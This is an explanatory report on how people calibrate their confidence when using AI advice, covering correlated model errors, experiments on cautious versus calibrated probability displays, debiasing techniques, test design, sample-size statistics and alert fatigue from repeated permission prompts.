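Suppose four models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, all four will be right on 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of the questions and all wrong on only 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. When they agree, they are almost certainly right:

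0.4096 / (0.4096 + 0.0016) ≈ 99.6%

Now suppose that every model gets the same tenth of the questions wrong, perhaps because an error appears all over the web. To be right 80% of the time overall, each model must get about 89% of the other questions right. All four are right on about 56% of the questions and all wrong on about 10%, so a unanimous answer is right only about 85% of the time. When at least one model disagrees, the first model is still right about 70% of the time.

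In the second case, agreement justifies about five points of extra confidence, and a user who treats it as proof will be 15 points overconfident. Each model's accuracy is the same in both cases, so she can't tell from published accuracy rates which case she is in. She would have to check some unanimous answers. Models from different companies may share fewer mistakes than two versions of the same model, but they probably learn from much of the same text.

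Qazi and colleagues tested a cue of this kind on 72 physicians in a 2026 trial. The physicians worked on six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, which gave deliberately flawed advice in three of them. The cue combined the model's accuracy on a benchmark with a traffic light built from three other models. It raised the physicians' reasoning scores by 7.6 percentage points. That is about half the 14-point gap between physicians given flawed advice and those given error-free advice in the 2025 trial, although the comparison is rough. If the whole benefit came from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 15 points in those cases.

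The traffic light probably had more effect than the benchmark figure, since only the light could flag particular cases, but the two were shown together, so their effects can't be separated with confidence. The deliberate errors may also have made the light look more useful than it would be in practice, because other models are probably less likely to share a planted error than one ChatGPT makes by itself.

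A reasoning score measures the quality of a physician's diagnosis, not how well her confidence matches her accuracy. A red light could improve both by prompting her to reconsider a case she would have got wrong, but a green light could leave her diagnosis unchanged and make her too sure of it, particularly if she thinks it means someone has checked the answer.

### One AI shown in three ways

A displayed probability can also change how people judge once they no longer have the AI. The best evidence is an experiment in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, a November 2026 preprint by Hegeman and colleagues. They asked 300 online participants to judge whether white blood cells were blasts, immature cells that are a sign of cancer when their numbers are abnormal.

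Participants first studied 40 labelled examples, then went through three phases:

1. They gave the probability that each of 100 cells was a blast and saw the correct answer after each one.
2. They judged another 100 cells and saw an AI's prediction after each judgment, in place of the correct answer.
3. They judged 180 cells with no AI and no feedback, for a chance of a four-dollar bonus that rose as their Brier score improved.

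Participants knew that half the cells in every phase were blasts and that the AI was about 94% accurate. Everyone used the same AI, but 100 people saw each of three displays.

The cautious display showed the AI's original probabilities. The AI had been trained to predict the statistically corrected average of skilled annotators' probabilities, so its probabilities were about as uncertain as a person's, even though it was far more accurate than the novices. The second display showed the same probabilities after the researchers had adjusted them to match the AI's accuracy. The adjustment changed no verdicts but made the probabilities much more extreme, with more than four fifths of the cells at 10% or below or at 90% or above. The third display gave only the verdict, "blast" or "non-blast".

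| | Cautious | Corrected | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's calibration error | 0.036 | 0.005 | – |
| People's calibration error before seeing the AI | 0.063 | 0.062 | 0.067 |
| Change in their calibration error | −0.020 | no clear change | no clear change |
| People's accuracy before | 70% | 69% | 67% |
| Change in their accuracy, in points | +3.8 | +3.0 | +2.6 |

Only the cautious display improved people's later calibration, although it reflected the AI's actual accuracy less well than the other display did. People who saw it ended with a calibration error of about 0.041, close to the cautious AI's own 0.036, and their ECE fell by about 0.046. Their advantage over each of the other two groups was statistically significant. Accuracy improved by similar amounts in all three groups, so it can't explain the difference.

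Hegeman and colleagues also fitted a curve that shows how the novices' probabilities related to reality. For a stated probability x and an actual frequency P, the curve is:

log(P / (1 − P)) = α × log(x / (1 − x)) + β

A person with no systematic error has an α of 1 and a β of 0. If α is below 1, their probabilities are too close to 0 and 100%. In the group with the cautious display, α rose from 0.29 before novices saw the AI to 0.55 afterwards. If β is 0, then when they said a cell was 90% likely to be a blast, it was one about 65% of the time before and about 77% of the time afterwards. Their calibration improved a great deal, but they were still overconfident.

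#### Why the well-calibrated display did not teach

A well-calibrated AI that is right 94% of the time has to be very certain about most cells, but a novice who is right about 70% of the time should be much less certain. If she copies the AI's confidence, as many of Li and colleagues' participants seemed to do in the income-guessing experiment, she will be more than 20 points overconfident.

Before they saw the AI, the novices gave extreme probabilities (at most 10% or at least 90%) almost half the time. The AI's probabilities in the corrected display were extreme even more often, so the novices had no reason to become less extreme. They kept giving extreme answers about as often as before, as did the people who saw only verdicts. With the cautious display, the share of extreme answers fell below 40%.

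Hegeman and colleagues argue that as an AI improves, beginners can learn less from its well-calibrated probabilities about how unsure to be. They imagine a perfect AI, whose calibrated probabilities would all be exactly 0 or 100%. Showing people those probabilities is the same as telling them the right answer each time, and that kind of feedback doesn't teach calibration.

The cautious display therefore seems to have helped because its confidence level happened to suit these novices. It might have made people who were already cautious underconfident. The experiment tested one level of caution on one task. Hegeman and colleagues suggest that designers could adjust the level to each learner, but nobody has tested this yet.

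#### Whether people learned which cells were hard

Novices could have improved either by moving all their probabilities toward 50% or by learning to recognise difficult cells and becoming less certain only about those. The second way would also have raised their resolution.

Resolution rose by 0.010 in the cautious group, from 0.058, but it also rose a little in the other groups, and the differences between groups could be due to chance. A modest benefit over the corrected display is still possible, with a plausible range from a loss of 0.001 to a gain of 0.017. Since calibration error and resolution count equally in the Brier score, a gain of 0.017 would improve the score almost as much as the whole improvement in calibration did.

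Hegeman and colleagues therefore ran another test, using the fitted curve to correct the probabilities each person gave before and after using the AI. If someone had only moved every probability toward 50% by the same rule, the correction would undo the move and the two sets would look alike. If she had learned which cells were hard, the later set would be more spread out, with easy cells nearer to 0% or 100%.

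The later probabilities were very slightly more spread out in all three groups. The groups that saw probabilities gained no more than the group that saw only verdicts, which received no information about which cells were hard. The researchers had not planned this comparison and made it by eye from a graph, so it is weaker evidence than the calibration result. Together with the resolution scores, it suggests that people mostly just became less extreme.

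That is still a real improvement for people who will later judge cells alone, but it is less useful to those who keep using the AI. Participants always gave their probabilities before they saw the AI's prediction, so the experiment measured confidence in their own judgments, not in judgments made with the AI.

### A true number or a helpful one

The confidence level that best reflects an AI's accuracy may not be the most helpful one to show users, and the most helpful level depends on the goal. Hegeman and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people made more accurate decisions when the AI exaggerated its confidence, because they trusted it more. A designer might raise an accurate AI's displayed confidence to improve users' immediate decisions, or lower it to improve their own judgment for later.

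The obvious objection to lowering it is that the display would be false, and a user who believes it can make worse decisions. Suppose a specialist is 85% sure that a cell is healthy, and she is well calibrated. The AI classifies it as a blast. In cases like this the AI is right 94% of the time, but the display shows 75%. If their mistakes are unrelated and the two kinds of cell are equally common, the chance that the cell is a blast is:

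With the true figure: (0.94 × 0.15) / (0.94 × 0.15 + 0.06 × 0.85) ≈ 73%

With the displayed figure: (0.75 × 0.15) / (0.75 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.85) ≈ 35%

She would keep her own answer when she should have changed it. Neither she nor her patient agreed to accept worse decisions now in return for better judgment later. If she found out, she might also stop believing the AI's other numbers.

Hegeman and colleagues reply that their results do "not license covertly misreporting model uncertainty". They want the AI's calibrated probability to remain available and accurately disclosed. They say any altered number should be a separate teaching signal with an explicit purpose and rules for its use.

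This answers the charge of deception, but it is unclear whether the cautious number still works once people know it is too low. There is some reason to think it does, because participants knew that the AI was 94% accurate and still became less extreme after seeing its cautious probabilities. But knowing an AI's overall accuracy is different from seeing each number labeled as too low, and a learner who sees that label may ignore the number.

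A designer could avoid the problem by labeling the number accurately. The cautious AI had learned to predict the probability that skilled annotators would give for a cell being a blast. "Skilled annotators would probably put this at about 75%" could therefore be an accurate label, if the designer checked that it held for new cells. It would also give a novice a more suitable standard than a machine that is almost always right. The designer could show the AI's own calibrated probability beside it, or show the annotators' figure only in practice sessions, where no patient depends on the answer.

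## Choosing a procedure and testing whether it works

People can choose what they do before and after they read an AI's answer, even though most can't change how the AI displays its confidence. The same step can help with one AI and harm with another, so the choice should start from the task. Published experiments are only a rough guide to that choice, because 20 of the 22 reliance studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices or crowd workers, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise.

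### A working procedure

1. Find out whether anyone ever learns the true answers, and how soon. Without true answers from real work, people have to practise on old cases.
2. Estimate how often the AI is wrong on this task by checking at least 50 of its answers. Until a team knows this, it can't tell whether its members need to be more sceptical or less.
3. Compare the cost of accepting a wrong answer with the cost of rejecting a right one.
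4. Work out how much time each decision allows. A two-minute exercise suits a diagnosis but not the sorting of 200 invoices a day.

The table gives a recommendation for each common situation. "Tested with AI" means people used the technique while an AI was helping them, whatever the researchers measured.

| Situation | Recommendation | Status | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers arrive soon | Record real work and draw separate calibration curves for unaided and assisted answers | Untested | – |
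| True answers arrive late or never | Practise on similar cases with known answers and study the curve | Tested with AI | Calibration of self-confidence, which improved |
| The AI is rarely wrong and mistakes are cheap | Accept its answers, use its checked hit rate as joint confidence, and check a random sample | Untested | – |
| The AI is often wrong or mistakes are costly, and there is a minute to spare | Answer before seeing the AI's answer | Tested with AI | Overreliance, which fell, but not calibration |
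| The same, with several minutes to spare | Write one or two specific reasons why the answer could be wrong, then check them | Tested only without AI, and without the checking | Calibration, which improved |
| A plan that starts in days or weeks | Run a premortem, and state a probability before it and after revising the plan | Tested only without AI | Confidence and risks found, but not calibration |
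| Each decision takes seconds | Skip the prompts and show a warning when other models disagree | Tested with AI | Physicians' reasoning scores, which rose, but not calibration |

A team should begin with one technique. Nobody has tested these combinations, and if a team adopts three at once and its results get worse, it won't know which one to drop.

It makes sense to save the demanding steps for cases where the AI is likely to be wrong. In 2026 experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, a program chose the kind of help for each question. The results support this idea less strongly than they seem to, because the program measured the AI's certainty by whether the AI's answer was right, a simplification the researchers call unrealistic. A real system has only imperfect signs of an error, so the benefit would probably be smaller.

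Time pressure is a problem for every technique. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a survey in which people relied on AI more when they were short of time or knew little about the subject. People are therefore likely to skip a voluntary debiasing step when they need it most.

### When less overreliance means more mistakes

Suppose a team of accountants uses an AI to decide whether expenses are tax-deductible. The AI is right on 90 of 100 expenses. The accountants accept 8 of its 10 errors and reject 2 of its 90 correct answers. After adopting a technique that makes them more critical, they accept only 5 of the errors but reject 6 of the correct answers. These are yes-or-no questions, so rejecting an error always gives the right answer.

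The right side of the table shows what would happen with an AI that is wrong 30% of the time, if the accountants reacted to right and wrong answers at the same rates and with the same confidence.

| | AI wrong 10% of the time: before | After | AI wrong 30% of the time: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors accepted | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 24 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Correct AI answers rejected | 2 of 90 | 6 of 90 | 1.6 of 70 | 4.7 of 70 |
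| Final accuracy | 90% | 89% | 74.4% | 80.3% |
| Average confidence | 92% | 85% | 92% | 85% |
| Confidence minus accuracy, in points | +2 | −4 | +17.6 | +4.7 |

With the better AI, overreliance falls from 80% to 50%, but accuracy also falls by a point, because the accountants catch three more errors but reject four more correct answers. They go from slightly overconfident to underconfident by twice as much, so they may send a senior partner expenses that don't need a second look. With the worse AI, the same change in behaviour raises accuracy by about 6 points and removes most of their overconfidence.

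For an AI with error rate e, the change in accuracy is:

0.30 × e − 0.044 × (1 − e)

The technique breaks even when the error rate, e, is about 13%. A team that has checked only 50 answers and found 5 errors can't be sure whether its error rate is above or below that point, because the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%.

A technique that slightly lowers accuracy can still be worth using if it prevents the more costly mistakes. Perhaps the AI's errors are mostly claims for expenses that the tax office will disallow, while the accountants' mistaken rejections mostly leave out expenses they could have claimed. The technique then replaces three improper claims with four missed ones, which is worthwhile if an improper claim costs over a third more than a missed one.

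On questions with many possible answers, people who reject an error may replace it with another. If the accountants found the right answer only half the time after rejecting an error, accuracy with the better AI would fall from 89% to 86.5%. The technique would then improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 23% of the time.

#### The same pattern in an experiment

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Bo, Wan and Anderson recruited 400 people to answer two difficult law-school reasoning questions and estimate the number of beans in two jars. They answered, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice on the reasoning questions was deliberately wrong half the time. Some people saw the ordinary advice, and others saw it with a reminder to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted, or with the answer implied but not stated.

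These are the results for the reasoning questions when people's first answers differed from the advice:

| Form of advice | Followed right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 44% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Answer implied | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and implied answers made people significantly better at resisting wrong advice. They also seemed to make people follow right advice less often, although those drops could be due to chance. If the averages are accurate, implied answers would lead to better choices only if the AI were right in less than about 70% of disagreements, and highlighting only if it were right in less than about 56%. A good AI advising novices could easily be right more often than that.

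The reminder appeared to help in both ways and significantly improved the ratio of good to bad reliance. But this was the only significant result among 12 comparisons of that ratio across the two tasks, so it may well be a fluke. On the reasoning questions, people's confidence also rose more after they made the wrong choice about the advice than after they made the right one. This pattern is a bad sign for resolution, though calibration can't be measured from their 1-to-5 confidence ratings.

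### Designing the test

For every case, the team should record the person's own answer and self-confidence, the AI's answer, the final answer and joint confidence, the true outcome, and the version of the AI. Raees and Papangelis set out the eight possible combinations that arise when the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer can each be right or wrong. Cases where the person and the AI already agree provide little evidence of how well the person chooses between the two answers, but the team still needs these cases to measure calibration.

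Writing down an answer first is itself a form of cognitive forcing, as Bo and colleagues acknowledge. To test that step, the accountants need a comparison group that skips it and reports only joint confidence.

#### Who gets the technique, and when

A test should assign the technique at random, because volunteers may already be more careful than their colleagues. Randomizing people is usually better than randomizing individual cases, because someone who has to list objections on some cases may start thinking of them on the others too, which hides part of the effect.

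Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, analyse this problem for trials of AI assistance itself. They found that only 51 of 274 trials had dealt with the way people's behaviour changes as they keep using an AI. They separate the effect of first use from the effect of getting used to it:

Total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

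The same equation applies to a debiasing technique. Suppose a prompt raises people's accuracy by 4 points when they first see it, but after 200 cases habituation has lowered their accuracy by 5 points. They are now 1 point less accurate than if they had never seen the prompt, but someone who tested it for only one day would have concluded that it worked.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a design in which some people always have the assistance, some never do, and others start or stop at different times. For the accountants' technique, comparing new and experienced users in the same week would distinguish the effects of habituation from those of changes in the work, such as harder cases at the end of the tax year. Following people who stop using the technique would show whether any benefit lasts. In a team of twelve, four people could use it throughout, four could never use it, two could start halfway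 and two could stop halfway, but groups this small would reveal only very large effects.

Someone who works alone can toss a coin each Monday to decide whether to use the technique that week, then compare the weeks with and without it. Habits from one week will carry over into the next, so this comparison will probably understate any lasting effect.

#### Enough wrong answers

An AI that is right 90% of the time makes only about 10 errors in 100 cases, too few to measure overreliance well. The team can collect more of the AI's real errors from old cases and test people on a set in which half its answers are wrong. Because the cases are old, no client is harmed if someone accepts a wrong answer.

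Such a set can't show whether joint confidence is right for normal work. A person who accepts everything and correctly reports 90% confidence in her daily work would look 40 points overconfident. She might also notice the errors and become more suspicious than usual. The team therefore needs a second set with the normal mix of right and wrong answers to measure calibration. It can estimate everyday accuracy from the error-heavy set by weighting the results:

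Everyday accuracy = 0.9 × accuracy when the AI is right + 0.1 × accuracy when the AI is wrong

This assumes that people treat each kind of answer as they would in normal work, so it helps to compare the estimate with their accuracy on the normal set.

#### Testing again later

About a month later, the team should repeat the test without prompts, both with the AI and without it. It should then test people on a different task, such as checking contracts. If they do well on expenses but no better than the comparison group on contracts, the training has not transferred and they will need practice on contracts too.

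The team should decide before the first test what would count as success. Otherwise, someone will probably find at least one measure that improved by chance. A sensible standard is that confidence moves closer to accuracy, while accuracy and resolution don't get worse.

### How much of the result is chance

The standard error shows roughly how far a measured hit rate will typically be from the true one:

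Standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the true hit rate and n is the number of answers. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 5.7 percentage points with 50 answers and 2.8 with 200. The measured rate will be within two standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time, so someone whose true rate is 80% could easily score from 69% to 91% on 50 answers.

Comparing two groups adds the uncertainty of both. With 200 answers in each, the standard error of the difference is 4 points. A test would need about 900 answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85%. It would need nearly 15,000 per group to detect the accountants' fall from 90% to 89%.

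Even these numbers are too low if each person answers many questions, because one person's answers tend to be similar. If differences between people account for 5% of the variation, 1,000 answers from 20 people are only as informative as about 290 independent answers in a comparison between groups. A small team can detect large problems, such as 15 points of overconfidence, but it can't prove that a technique does no harm.

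#### Why good calibration looks worse than it is

Expected calibration error (ECE) also overstates miscalibration in small samples, because chance gaps between confidence and accuracy add up instead of cancelling. Suppose a perfectly calibrated person spreads 50 answers evenly over five confidence levels from 55% to 95%. Her true ECE is 0, but she will score about 0.10 on average, and about 0.05 with 200 answers.

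Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* with a simulated AI model that was perfectly calibrated. With 200 answers in 15 bins, its measured calibration error was consistently large. They found that the bias is worst when calibration is perfect and shrinks if every bin contains the same number of answers.

Small samples can make a successful technique look weaker than it is. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) reports that a language model whose confidence was far from its accuracy had an average ECE of 0.263 in samples of 50 answers and 0.240 in samples of 500, so the small samples added only about 0.02. If someone improved from a true ECE of 0.24 to 0, a test with 50 answers might therefore show a fall from about 0.26 to 0.10, even though no calibration error remained.

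*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) describes how to estimate this bias and subtract it. A simpler approach for a small team is to compare the same number of answers from each group, use at most five bins, and rely mainly on average confidence minus average accuracy, which needs no bins.

#### A new model needs a new test

An update can change the AI's error rate, the kind of mistakes it makes and how sure it sounds. If the accountants' AI improved from 70% to 90% accuracy, the technique that had been helping them would start to lower their accuracy.

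Combining results from two versions of an assistant can also hide miscalibration. Suppose a person always reports 80% confidence. She is right on 70 of 100 answers with the old version and 90 of 100 with the new one. Her combined accuracy is 80%, which matches her reported confidence, although she was 10 points overconfident before the update and is 10 points underconfident now. She should start a new calibration curve whenever the version changes.

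### Signs that the technique is failing

#### Ritual answers

When people start answering a prompt out of habit, they spend less time on it and their replies get shorter and more generic, such as "the AI could have missed something". *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, cites a study in which people's attention to a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. Part of such a drop is harmless, because people don't need to reread the same words. The drop matters more when the prompt applies to a new case each time.

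A high approval rate is also ambiguous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding assistant approved 97% of requests to take an action. But most of those actions were probably safe, so careful users would have approved nearly all the requests too.

Inserting a case that people should reject is more informative. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

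Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it used these results to argue for replacing the requests with its own automatic check. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own code, and those who had clicked through 50 requests may have been hastier from the start. Even so, a fall this large is a good reason to retest a prompt after people have seen it dozens of times.

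The right remedy depends on why people stopped paying attention to prompts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two possible causes of alert fatigue among clinicians. They may have too much work and too many uninformative alerts to sort through, or they may have become desensitised to an alert they have seen many times. Showing fewer prompts should help in both cases, while rewording a prompt makes sense only in the second.

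Timing and appearance matter too. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's chart for another reason. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) found that people used to a frequent, harmless notification also paid less attention to a security warning they saw only once, particularly if the two looked alike. A prompt to reconsider an AI's answer should therefore look different from the software's routine messages.

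#### Confidence that falls equally

The accountants' average confidence fell from 92% to 85%. Suppose they had been 93% confident in their right answers and 83% in their wrong ones, and are now at 86% and 76%. Both figures fell by seven points, so their confidence is no more useful for deciding which answers to check.

If they were instead 90% confident in their right answers and about 45% in their wrong ones, their average confidence would still be 85%, four points below their accuracy, but they could find most of their mistakes by checking the answers they doubted. The team should therefore report average confidence separately for right and wrong answers.

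#### People stop using it

Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist interviewed by Communications of the ACM, expects professionals to put up with demanding steps when the stakes are high, but says that in routine work "users typically abandon systems that impose cognitive demands". Professionals also seem to look for ways around such steps. Anthropic reports that 62% of users of its coding assistant had at some point turned off permission requests or told the program to stop asking about a type of command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off.

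A team can easily miss this if it analyses only the people who kept using the technique. Suppose 40% of the accountants keep using it and become 5 points more accurate, while the rest drop it and gain nothing. The average benefit across the whole group is 2 points, and even the 5-point gain may partly reflect the diligence of those who persisted. The team should analyse everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, and ask those who stopped why they did. If the step took too long, the team can limit it to the decisions where mistakes matter most and test it again.
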